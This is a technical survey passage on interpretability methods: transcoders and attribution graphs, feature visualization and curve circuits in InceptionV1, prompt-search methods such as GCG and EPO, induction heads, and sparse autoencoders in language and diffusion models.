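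In a one-layer transformer without MLPs, freezing the attention patterns makes the token scores linear in the input tokens, so researchers can read the model's behaviour from its matrices. Elhage and colleagues found a systematic error this way. One head made both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. Separate matrices determined where the head attended and which words it promoted, so it couldn't promote "mind" only after "in" and "bay" only after "at", and it also made "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

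Networks without input-dependent weights over positions have no attention heads to analyze. In a classic recurrent network, the state update is nonlinear, so no single weight describes how much of an earlier word remains in the state at a later one. Mamba is closer to attention. Its state update becomes linear once its input-dependent settings are fixed, so researchers can compute an implicit attention pattern from it.

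### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how a model arrived at one particular output. It combines the shared stream, frozen attention and a sparse dictionary. The main obstacle is the MLP, because its nonlinearity makes the effect of an early feature on a later one depend on everything else in the input. A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP. Whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation it receives, a transcoder receives the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

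$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

For any given token, only a few of the feature strengths $f_i$ are above zero, and $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the stream.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can write to that layer and every later one:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

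Here $a^\ell$ holds the feature strengths at layer $\ell$, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, had 30 million features.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, all of which the original had completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This isn't accurate enough to explain a specific prediction, so Ameisen and colleagues built a local replacement model for each prompt. They added each MLP's reconstruction error back as a constant and froze the attention patterns and LayerNorm denominators. The local model reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt, and the input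 to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors.

The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is its strength times a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The weight measures how strongly the source's output, after passing through the frozen attention heads, aligns with the direction that the target reads. Suppose a "plural noun" feature has strength 2 at "apples" and writes along (0.6, 0.8). A head copies 0.8 of this to "box", where a "plural verb comes next" feature reads along (1, 0.5). The dot product of the two directions is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the weight is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the contribution is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If the target's total input is 2.0, the other 0.4 comes from other features, tokens or errors. Pruning the small contributions typically removes about 90% of the graph's nodes and loses about 20% of the explained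 behaviour.

Freezing the attention patterns leaves a large gap, because the graph can't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" made the model predict "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is the main thing an induction circuit determines. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph also omits the step that identifies 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues suggest attributing each attention score to pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, although the number of pairs grows quadratically. *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions*, a later work cited in *CLT-Forge* (2026), addresses this problem.

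Reconstruction errors and inactive features leave other gaps in attribution graphs. When a request for malware had scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were reconstruction errors, so researchers couldn't trace what led the model to refuse. The graphs also omit features that the model suppressed, so they can't show that familiar names switch off Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features.

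The local replacement model can produce the same output as the original model but work differently. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Predictions about individual pairs of features were more accurate. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablating the earlier feature.

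Shabalin and Piotrowski raise a more basic doubt about transcoders. They examined 13 public transcoders for ordinary dense transformers and found that many features closely matched single neurons in the original MLP. In late layers, these features often made up about half of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 4B, they accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. The other features tended to differ between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found preliminary evidence in two small models that cross-layer connections don't reflect the original computation.

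If the useful features are mostly neurons, researchers could build graphs from the neurons directly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) showed that in some settings this can work as well as using learned features. It would make the method more portable by removing the need to train cross-layer transcoders for each new model, which Barez and colleagues note can take thousands of GPU-hours for a 9-billion-parameter model. But neurons miss some specific concepts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the best neuron almost never did. Neuron graphs also don't address the attention gap.

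Researchers have applied attribution graphs beyond text-only models, though so far mostly to networks with the same basic parts. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) follows the usual method of replacing MLPs and freezing attention. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) also holds fixed which features are active and treats normalization as simple rescaling. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to an image diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture over many steps. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step, so it covers far less of the model's behaviour than a graph for a predicted word.

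Most graphs explain the score of a next token, but this requirement has proved easy to drop. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) instead traces the score of a linear probe, which can be computed at any layer. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to handle. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders on them, because a single layer may already have so many neurons that a transcoder of normal size can barely improve on the neurons themselves.

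The table gives the main assumption behind each method, where it breaks down, and the best-known repair.

| Method | What it assumes | What breaks it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Comparable sites in two runs | Mixture-of-experts routing, which mixes two kinds of effect | Hold the expert choices fixed |
| Linear probe | Roughly linear features | Recurrent networks with nonlinear codes | A nonlinear probe, which may compute the property itself |
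| Sparse autoencoder | Roughly linear features, few active at once | Recurrent networks with nonlinear codes | A dictionary designed for the code, if researchers know its form |
| Neuron-level analysis | A privileged basis | A transformer's residual stream | Study MLP neurons, or learn directions with a dictionary |
| Logit lens | Layers that add to a shared stream, with consistent coordinates and later updates near zero on average | Normalization after the addition; also some pre-norm transformers, such as BLOOM | The tuned lens for pre-norm models; unclear for post-norm |
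| Tuned lens | Layers that add to a shared stream | Normalization after the addition | None established |
| Attention-head analysis | Weights over positions that make the head linear once fixed | Classic recurrent networks | None for these; an implicit attention pattern for Mamba |
| Transcoders and attribution graphs | MLPs that a sparse model can imitate, a shared stream, and linearity once attention and normalization are frozen | Mixture-of-experts layers; in any transformer, behaviour that depends on where attention goes | Use neurons instead of transcoders; attribute attention scores to pairs of features |

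## From image classifiers to transformers: feature visualization and circuits

Many of the ideas that researchers now apply to language models come from work on InceptionV1, an image classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Between 2017 and 2021, Chris Olah and collaborators used it to refine feature visualization, which produces a picture that strongly activates a chosen neuron. They also used it to develop circuit analysis, which uses the weights between neurons to explain how the network builds that neuron from earlier ones. Both methods proved difficult to apply to language models, for different reasons.

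### Making a picture that activates a neuron

Training changes a network's weights. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the input instead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and compute the gradient of the neuron's activation $a$ with respect to the image $x$. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter. They then move every pixel a small step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat:

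$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x)$$

Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ on a two-pixel image, where 1 is white and 0 is black. The image (0.6, 0.5) gives an activation of 0.1. The gradient is (1, −1), so a step of size 0.1 changes the image to (0.7, 0.4) and raises the activation to 0.3. After three more steps the image is (1.0, 0.1), a bright pixel next to a dark one, which is the edge this neuron detects.

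On a real network, this procedure alone gives mostly noise, a fine speckle that activates the neuron strongly but has no recognizable content. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert don't fully understand why, but they trace part of the problem to layers that skip pixels or pool neighbouring ones, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

Much of the research on feature visualization has therefore gone into regularizers, constraints that keep the image closer to a natural one. The simplest penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step, but they suppress real edges along with the noise. Another approach is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that the result has to activate the neuron under many small transformations $T$:

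$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_T\big[a(T(x))\big] - \lambda R(x)$$

Here $R$ is any further penalty, such as the one on neighbouring pixels. A speckle that depends on the exact alignment of pixels no longer activates the neuron when the image moves slightly, while a picture of an eye still does. A third approach restricts the search to images from a generator trained on photographs. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell what came from the neuron and what from the generator.

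Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized most of their images for 2,560 steps. At each step, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also represented the image as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels, which produced better images faster.

A single visualization can still mislead. One neuron's visualization showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. Adding a term that rewards a set of images for differing from one another produced some images without eyes, but they all shared the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly supported the fur interpretation, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour.

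### Reading a curve detector from its weights

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, turned this work into a research programme based on three claims, which they called speculative:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in activation space, and often to single neurons.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
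- Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This is the universality hypothesis.

Their most thoroughly studied example is a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, each responding to curves at a particular orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on one of them. Feature visualization always produced curves, even when the optimization included a term that rewards variety. But this shows only what activates the neuron most, so Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron.

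Images that activated the neuron strongly reliably showed curves at the right orientation. Weaker activations were harder to interpret. The neuron was active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted the images by activation, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images.

Photographs don't allow much control, so the researchers also drew artificial curves. The best drawings raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above average. Colour and brightness made little difference, but barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move an activation by several standard deviations.

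The weights show how the network builds these neurons. The layers before contain simpler curve detectors, and a convolution combines their outputs over a 5-by-5 grid of positions. If $e_\theta(p)$ is the activation of the early detector for orientation $\theta$ at position $p$, the later neuron computes

$$a(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_\theta \sum_\delta W_\theta[\delta]\; e_\theta(p+\delta)\Big)$$

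where $\delta$ runs over the grid. For an early detector with a similar orientation, the positive weights on the grid trace out the curve itself. For one with the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

Suppose the curve covers five positions, with weights of 0.5 for the matching orientation and −0.5 for the opposite one, and $b = -1$. A matching curve activates the early detector at 1 in all five positions, so the later neuron's output is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. A curve that bends the other way gives −2.5 − 1 = −3.5, which ReLU sets to zero. A fragment that covers only one position gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which ReLU also sets to zero.

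A weight of 0.5 means little until one knows which features it connects, as *Visualizing Weights* also points out. The grids are slightly idealized because the real connection goes through an intermediate step, and Olah and colleagues ignored one ReLU when they multiplied its weights together.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built a network by hand from the algorithm they had found in InceptionV1's weights. Its neurons responded to artificial curves much as InceptionV1's did, across a range of sizes and orientations. This is the best evidence that the researchers understood the circuit. They had expected to spend a week studying the ten neurons, but it took them months.

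Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to several unrelated features. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron that responds to five features feeds into another that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues also found a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above and wheels below. The next layer spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which they called superposition.

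"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" described its evidence for universality as "anecdotal". It reported curve detectors, and neurons that respond to a boundary between coarse and fine patterns, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, all of which are convolutional image classifiers. If universality proved mostly false, the paper said, researchers would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

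### Can feature visualization be trusted?

A picture that maximizes a neuron's activation may say little about how the neuron handles ordinary photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by building a neuron whose visualization is deliberately wrong. They took a neuron $F$ that responds to feathers and a neuron $D$ that responds to doughnuts. They also trained a classifier $E$ to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that arise during feature visualization. Then they wired the three into a new neuron $A$:

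$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

A neuron can be made to respond to feathers in photographs while its feature visualization shows a doughnut. An added circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or an image being generated for a visualization. It passes the neuron the response of a feather-detecting unit for photographs, and that of a doughnut-detecting unit during visualization. Geirhos and colleagues altered every visualization in InceptionV1's last layer this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

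This matters to an auditor who receives a model from someone with something to hide. Their other experiment used an ordinary network, InceptionV1. They visualized the categories in its last layer, fed the pictures back in, and compared the activations with those from photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0, meaning that a visualization of "cat" produced activations about as unlike those of a cat photograph as a photograph of a pizza would. Similarity rose only in the last third.

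The experiment covered only neurons that represent whole categories, at the end of the network. Visualizations of curve detectors, which are a few layers from the input, might do better.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing where a function reaches its maximum and minimum, and its values there, is not enough to predict its other values, even if the function is known to be a neural network. For example, two neurons could have the same visualization but respond very differently to a real cat, because one's activation rises steadily as an image becomes more cat-like while the other's stays near zero until the image almost matches the visualization. The proof rules out a general guarantee that visualizations predict a neuron's other responses, but it doesn't show that visualizations of trained networks usually mislead.

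They recommend using feature visualization to explore, not to confirm, and combining it with dataset examples. The curve-detector work already met that standard, and it illustrates why the combination is useful. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate the curve-detecting neuron show clocks, so someone who looked only at photographs might conclude that it detects clocks, whereas the visualization shows just the curve.

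### Searching for text that activates a neuron

There are no tokens between "apples" and "pears", so some researchers have applied gradient ascent to the vectors that represent tokens rather than to the tokens themselves. But the optimized vector usually doesn't match any token, and the nearest real token may barely activate the neuron. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) report in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that earlier attempts on BERT, an early transformer, failed, while attempts on smaller models had moderate success.

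They adapted a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which other researchers had developed to find prompts that get past a model's safety training. GCG uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist of substitutions. If $g$ is the gradient of the activation with respect to the vector at one position, then replacing token $u$ with token $v$ should change the activation by roughly

$$\Delta \approx g^\top (e_v - e_u)$$

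where $e_u$ and $e_v$ are the tokens' vectors. With $g = (2, -1)$, "apples" at (0.5, 0.2) and "pears" at (0.9, 0.1), the estimate is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. GCG then runs the model on a sample from the shortlist, keeps the prompt with the highest activation, and repeats.

The resulting prompts are usually gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore added a regularizer for text, which penalizes the tokens' average surprise as measured by a language model. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), develops eight prompts at once with penalties of different strengths, so researchers can choose between fluent prompts and highly activating ones.

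"Fluent Dreaming for Language Models" uses evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO) to search for prompts that strongly activate a chosen neuron. In Pythia-12B, it identifies a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". EPO also found "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie for example", which a search through ordinary text would probably miss. This interpretation holds only for activations above 5, and many unrelated prompts activate the neuron more weakly. The search was also unreliable, with the highest activation in each run ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs from different starting points.

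Another neuron was hard to interpret even at its highest activations. It responded to words such as "modules", to numbered lists and to "depending". A better search can't fix this, because the neuron has no single meaning. Researchers turned instead to learned dictionaries of directions. Gorton (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 and found that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable helped represent interpretable features.

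Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, compared prompt-search methods on 486 sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Their method builds promising prompts from the model's predictions, then improves them with substitutions. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of features. EPO did worse than plain GCG on 63.2%, partly because EPO's prompts tend to become minor variations of each other, while GCG's are independent.

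The shortlist's ranking was a weak guide to which substitutions would improve the prompt. Those that did were spread almost evenly from top to bottom, although the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. GCG also got stuck easily. Runs from the same starting prompt ended at activations that differed by a median of 20% of the feature's highest activation on real text.

The regularizer did not carry over well either. In vision, a picture made without one is mostly noise. On text, Cardoso and colleagues found that adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered its activations, and three people who rated prompts for 60 features did not find the penalized prompts easier to interpret. Most prompts with very high activations were interpretable even when they weren't fluent. This evidence comes from one model, and fluent prompts may still help find realistic inputs that trigger a behaviour.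 *ContextBench* (2025) looks for such inputs with versions of EPO in which a second model rewrites the prompt or fills in the text around its most active tokens.

Searching a dataset is still the standard approach for language models. Researchers run a large body of text through the model once and record the examples that activate each feature most strongly. Cardoso and colleagues' optimization runs took about 80 seconds each, so a dictionary of 32,768 features would take about a month on one GPU. Optimization makes more sense for a few features of special interest.

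### Attention heads and the induction circuit

Circuits with attention have to be read differently from those in InceptionV1, where the weight between two neurons at a given offset is the same for every image. An attention head connects "box" to "apples" in one sentence and to a different word in the next, so there is no fixed grid of weights to inspect. When transformers arrived, many researchers plotted attention patterns instead, and Barez and colleagues recount the debate over whether the plots explain what a model does.

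Elhage and colleagues' query-key and output-value matrices let researchers read weights again, at least in small models. The induction circuit is an example. In the text "Ada Quill met Ada", with each word treated as one token, "Quill" is a good guess for the next word even if the name never appeared in training.

The first-layer head leaves a record of "Ada" at "Quill", which the second-layer head, called the induction head, matches against the last "Ada". The part of its score for "Quill" that comes from this record is

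$$x_{\text{Ada}}^\top\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_{\text{Ada}}$$

if the first head puts all its attention on the previous word. The superscripts give the layer. For an induction head, the product of the two matrices gives a high score when the tokens on either side are the same and a low score when they differ. If the score for "Quill" is 4 and the scores for the other three positions are 0, softmax gives "Quill" a weight of 0.95. The head's own output-value matrix then raises the prediction for whatever token it attends to.

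Like the 5-by-5 grid in the curve circuit, the matrix product connects a component in one layer to a component in a later one and stays the same for every input. But it connects whole vectors, and the score also depends on everything else in the stream. Large models, with many layers and MLPs in between, are much harder to read this way.

For larger models, researchers therefore needed other evidence. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by giving the models repeated sequences of random tokens. Memorized phrases don't help predict random tokens, so a head that attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and makes that token more likely to be predicted next, must be using the repetition.

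They wanted to know whether these heads explain in-context learning, the ability to predict later tokens better by using earlier ones. They measured in-context learning as the model's average loss (its prediction error) at the 500th token minus its average loss at the 50th. If the loss falls from 3.0 at the 50th token to 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. A lower score means more in-context learning.

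In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and the score improved sharply in the same period. One-layer models, which can't form the circuit, showed no such improvement. Timing alone is weak evidence because other things may develop in the same period, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one, much as Mamba's short convolution mixes neighbouring positions. With this change, the circuit no longer needs a separate head in an earlier layer. One-layer models then showed the sharp improvement too, and deeper models showed it sooner.

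"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" ablated attention heads one at a time in small models and found that removing induction heads did the most damage to in-context learning. It did not run these ablations on the largest models, where its evidence is mainly correlational. Some heads in those models both copied repeated text and did something more abstract, such as attending to the matching word in a translation. This suggests that induction heads contribute to more than literal repetition, but it does not show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them.

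### What carried over

The move from InceptionV1 to language models changed the input from pixels to tokens and the architecture from convolutions to attention, so difficulties caused by the input can easily be mistaken for effects of the architecture. Gradient ascent on the input is awkward for language models because tokens are discrete, and it would be just as awkward for a convolutional network that processes text. A transformer that processes images still has pixels to adjust. The loss of fixed grids of weights does come from the architecture, because it happens when attention replaces convolution, whatever the input.

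| Part of the vision work | Kind | In language transformers | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features as directions | Concept | Kept, with more use of learned directions and less of single neurons | Polysemantic neurons, also present in vision models |
| Circuits | Concept | Kept, with attention heads as additional parts | Architecture |
| Gradient ascent on the input | Procedure | Replaced by a search over token substitutions, which often gets stuck | Input |
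| Shifting, rotating and blurring | Procedure | Dropped; a fluency penalty is a poor substitute so far | Input |
| Strongest examples from a dataset | Procedure | Kept as the standard approach | No major change |
| Reading circuits from weights | Procedure | Possible in small models, with new mathematics | Architecture |
| Visualizations of InceptionV1's neurons | Trained tool | Left behind | Different network |
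| Curve detectors | Finding | No direct counterpart in text | Input |
| Polysemantic neurons | Finding | Also common | No major change |

The definition of a feature did not need revising for transformers, because *Zoom In* had already allowed for directions that are not single neurons. It is less clear whether universality holds across architectures. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, many more than the four classifiers in *Zoom In*, and induction heads formed in every model that had enough layers. But all 34 are transformers and all four classifiers are convolutional, so neither result shows that a circuit found in one architecture will form in another.

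## Sparse dictionaries in language, vision and diffusion models

Sparse autoencoders have spread to new architectures with far fewer changes than feature visualization or circuit analysis needed, because they train only on a network's activations. A researcher picks a layer, runs the network on many inputs, and saves one activation vector per token or image position. The result might be a table with a million rows and 4,096 columns. The training code works the same way whether attention, a convolution or a recurrent update produced the rows.

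The code that trains a sparse dictionary would also return one for a table of share prices, so a dictionary trained on a new architecture isn't, by itself, evidence that the network has features.

### From photographs to language models and back

Sparse dictionary learning is older than transformers. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a dictionary for small patches of natural photographs, with a penalty for using many entries at once. The learned entries were short edges at particular positions and orientations. According to Heap and colleagues, this result explained the receptive fields of simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex, which are the patterns of light those cells respond to.

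Classic sparse coding has a dictionary $D$ but no encoder. It finds the feature strengths for each input $x$ by a separate search:

$$z(x) = \arg\min_z \; \lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, \Omega(z)$$

where $\Omega$ penalizes using many entries. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with one matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinearity, which is much faster but can be less accurate. Take the toy dictionary with "plural" at (1, 0), "container" at (0, 1) and "French" at (0.6, 0.8). For the activation (1.2, 1.6), an encoder that only computes dot products and applies ReLU turns on all three features and reconstructs (2.4, 3.2), twice the right answer. A search would find that "French" alone is enough. Training reduces such errors, but Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, note that a gap can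 remain.

In 2023 two groups trained sparse autoencoders on small language transformers. According to Korznikov and colleagues, this early work found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. By 2024 researchers had scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and several open models.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) brought the method back to vision, applying it to the early layers of a classifier whose curve-detecting neurons researchers had studied for months. The dictionary contained additional curve detectors that filled gaps in that family of neurons. Examining one neuron at a time could not have revealed them. This result is more convincing than a list of labelled features because earlier work had already established what a curve detector looks like. A copy of InceptionV1 with random weights would still be a useful control, since Olshausen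 and Field got edges from photographs without using a network.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports examples of cross-layer superposition, in which a feature is spread over several layers. A dictionary trained on one layer would capture only part of such a feature.

In vision transformers, the average gain over neurons looks smaller. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each neuron or dictionary entry by how similar the images that activate it are, according to a separate image model. In CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the original neurons averaged about 0.48, and dictionary entries averaged 0.50 to 0.54, depending on the layer and dictionary size. Scores varied much more among entries than among neurons, so the gain for some entries was much larger than the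 average. The score measures only what activates a neuron or entry, so it doesn't show whether CLIP uses these features.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps some of its predictions, blanks out the rest and repeats. Because it doesn't generate text from left to right, its attention has to run in both directions. Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, two open models of this kind, are still transformers, so applying an interpretability method to them tests whether it works with a different way of training and generating text, more than whether it works with different layers.

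In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained top-k autoencoders on the residual stream at six depths of each diffusion model. They did the same, on the same text, for two ordinary language models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. The diffusion models required two decisions that ordinary models don't. Because a layer's activation at a blank may differ from its activation at a visible word, Wang and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for blanks and visible words. To steer a model that revises its whole text many times, they added the feature's direction at every step.

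To check the dictionaries, they replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the change in the model's loss:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{with reconstruction}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}}$$

Inserting a sparse autoencoder into an ordinary language model usually raises the loss, because the reconstruction discards some information. In early layers of the diffusion models, it sometimes lowered the loss, so the models predicted the missing words better with the autoencoder than without it. In Dream, this happened when the autoencoder could use only a few features at a time.

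The reconstruction may remove noise that would otherwise interfere with the model's computation, although nobody has tested this. Either way, a lower loss doesn't mean a more faithful dictionary. A perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so for someone who wants to know what the original model computes, even a decrease reflects an error. In LLaDA, the change in loss generally shrank towards zero as the autoencoder used more features.

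The reconstruction scores also need care, because Wang and colleagues define explained variance without subtracting the mean activation:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h\rVert_2^2}$$

Suppose a layer's activations are (10, 1) half the time and (10, −1) the other half. Always guessing the mean, (10, 0), scores 0 under the definition that Korznikov and colleagues use but 1 − 1/101 ≈ 0.99 under this one, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable.

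The steering test added a feature's direction while the model continued a neutral opening such as "Once upon a time". The overall score is $S = C + 0.3P$, where $C$ measures how much more the text expresses the feature's concept and $P$ is the relative fall in perplexity (a measure of how unnatural the text is). The table gives $S$ for one of the two pairs of models.

| Layer | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B, dictionary from blanks | Dream-7B, dictionary from visible words |
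|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Dream did better than Qwen at every layer except layer 14, and the difference was largest in the last layer. But Dream received steering at every position in each of 30 steps, whereas Qwen received it in a single pass. Wang and colleagues used the same range of steering strengths for both models, but the total amount of steering still differed. Dream's advantage may come from the repeated steering and have little to do with the dictionaries.

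Fluency also has a large effect on some scores. In the other pair, Llama's total score in the first layer tested was −2.29 and LLaDA's was 0.13, although their concept scores were much closer, at 0.08 and 0.14. Llama's total was so low because steering raised the perplexity of its text roughly ninefold.

The dictionaries can also help with questions that arise only for diffusion models, such as the order in which to fill in blanks. On 800 school mathematics problems, Dream answered 8% correctly when it filled in blanks in random order, and 56% and 59% in two orders that started with its most confident predictions. In those two orders, the active features at blank positions changed early and then stabilized, while in random order they changed less. This correlation across three orders suggests a possible explanation for the difference in accuracy but doesn't establish one.

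Dictionaries trained on Dream's base version also worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as dictionaries trained on it directly, except in the last layer. McCann gives similar examples of autoencoders that transferred between a base model and its chat version.

### Features without learning

One of Wang and colleagues' example features responds to the letters "ht", and its automatically generated label got a perfect score. Such scores are hard to interpret because Heap and colleagues got similar ones from large Pythia models with random weights.

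The gap depended on model size. Random versions of Pythia-70m scored noticeably worse than the trained model, while for Pythia-6.9b the results overlapped. This fits older work on one-layer transformers, where the scores separated trained models from random ones. Autoencoders also found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is unusual because it is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given sentence. Useful chess concepts are not necessarily this rare.

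A short derivation shows how an untrained network could pass this sparsity on. Suppose each input vector is a sum of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, with most of the strengths in $z$ at zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions are new, but the strengths are the same. With

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The layer moves the direction for "French" from (0.6, 0.8) to (2.2, 0.2). A French text at strength 2 becomes (4.4, 0.4), which is still a multiple of the new direction, so an autoencoder could find "French" after this layer even though the layer does nothing useful.

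Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which may add sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, the outputs were easier to describe with a few features than the inputs were. They leave open which of the two effects matters more in random transformers.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. One version froze the decoder directions at their random starting values. Another trained them but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A third froze the encoder. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing specific facts, compared with 0.72.

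The version whose directions can move slightly from their random starting points may score well because it has really learned something. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with some learned direction, and two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions almost never come that close. But if dictionaries this different get the same scores, the scores can't show which one matches the model's own features.

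### Simple baselines

Since there is no list of true features to check a dictionary against, one way to evaluate it is to test whether it helps with a task that people already care about. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines. For each task, they trained a probe on up to 128 dictionary features, choosing those whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with methods that used the model's activations directly, including plain logistic regression.

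Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the available methods improves results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and then tested it on new data. This avoids favouring the autoencoders, as comparing the best of many with one baseline would. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and overall performance was slightly worse than without autoencoder probes.

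Autoencoders gave no average gain with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes, and autoencoder probes did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong. The researchers had expected autoencoders to help most when data were poor, since a probe that uses a few meaningful features has less room to fit noise. Autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data, for instance by being in another language.

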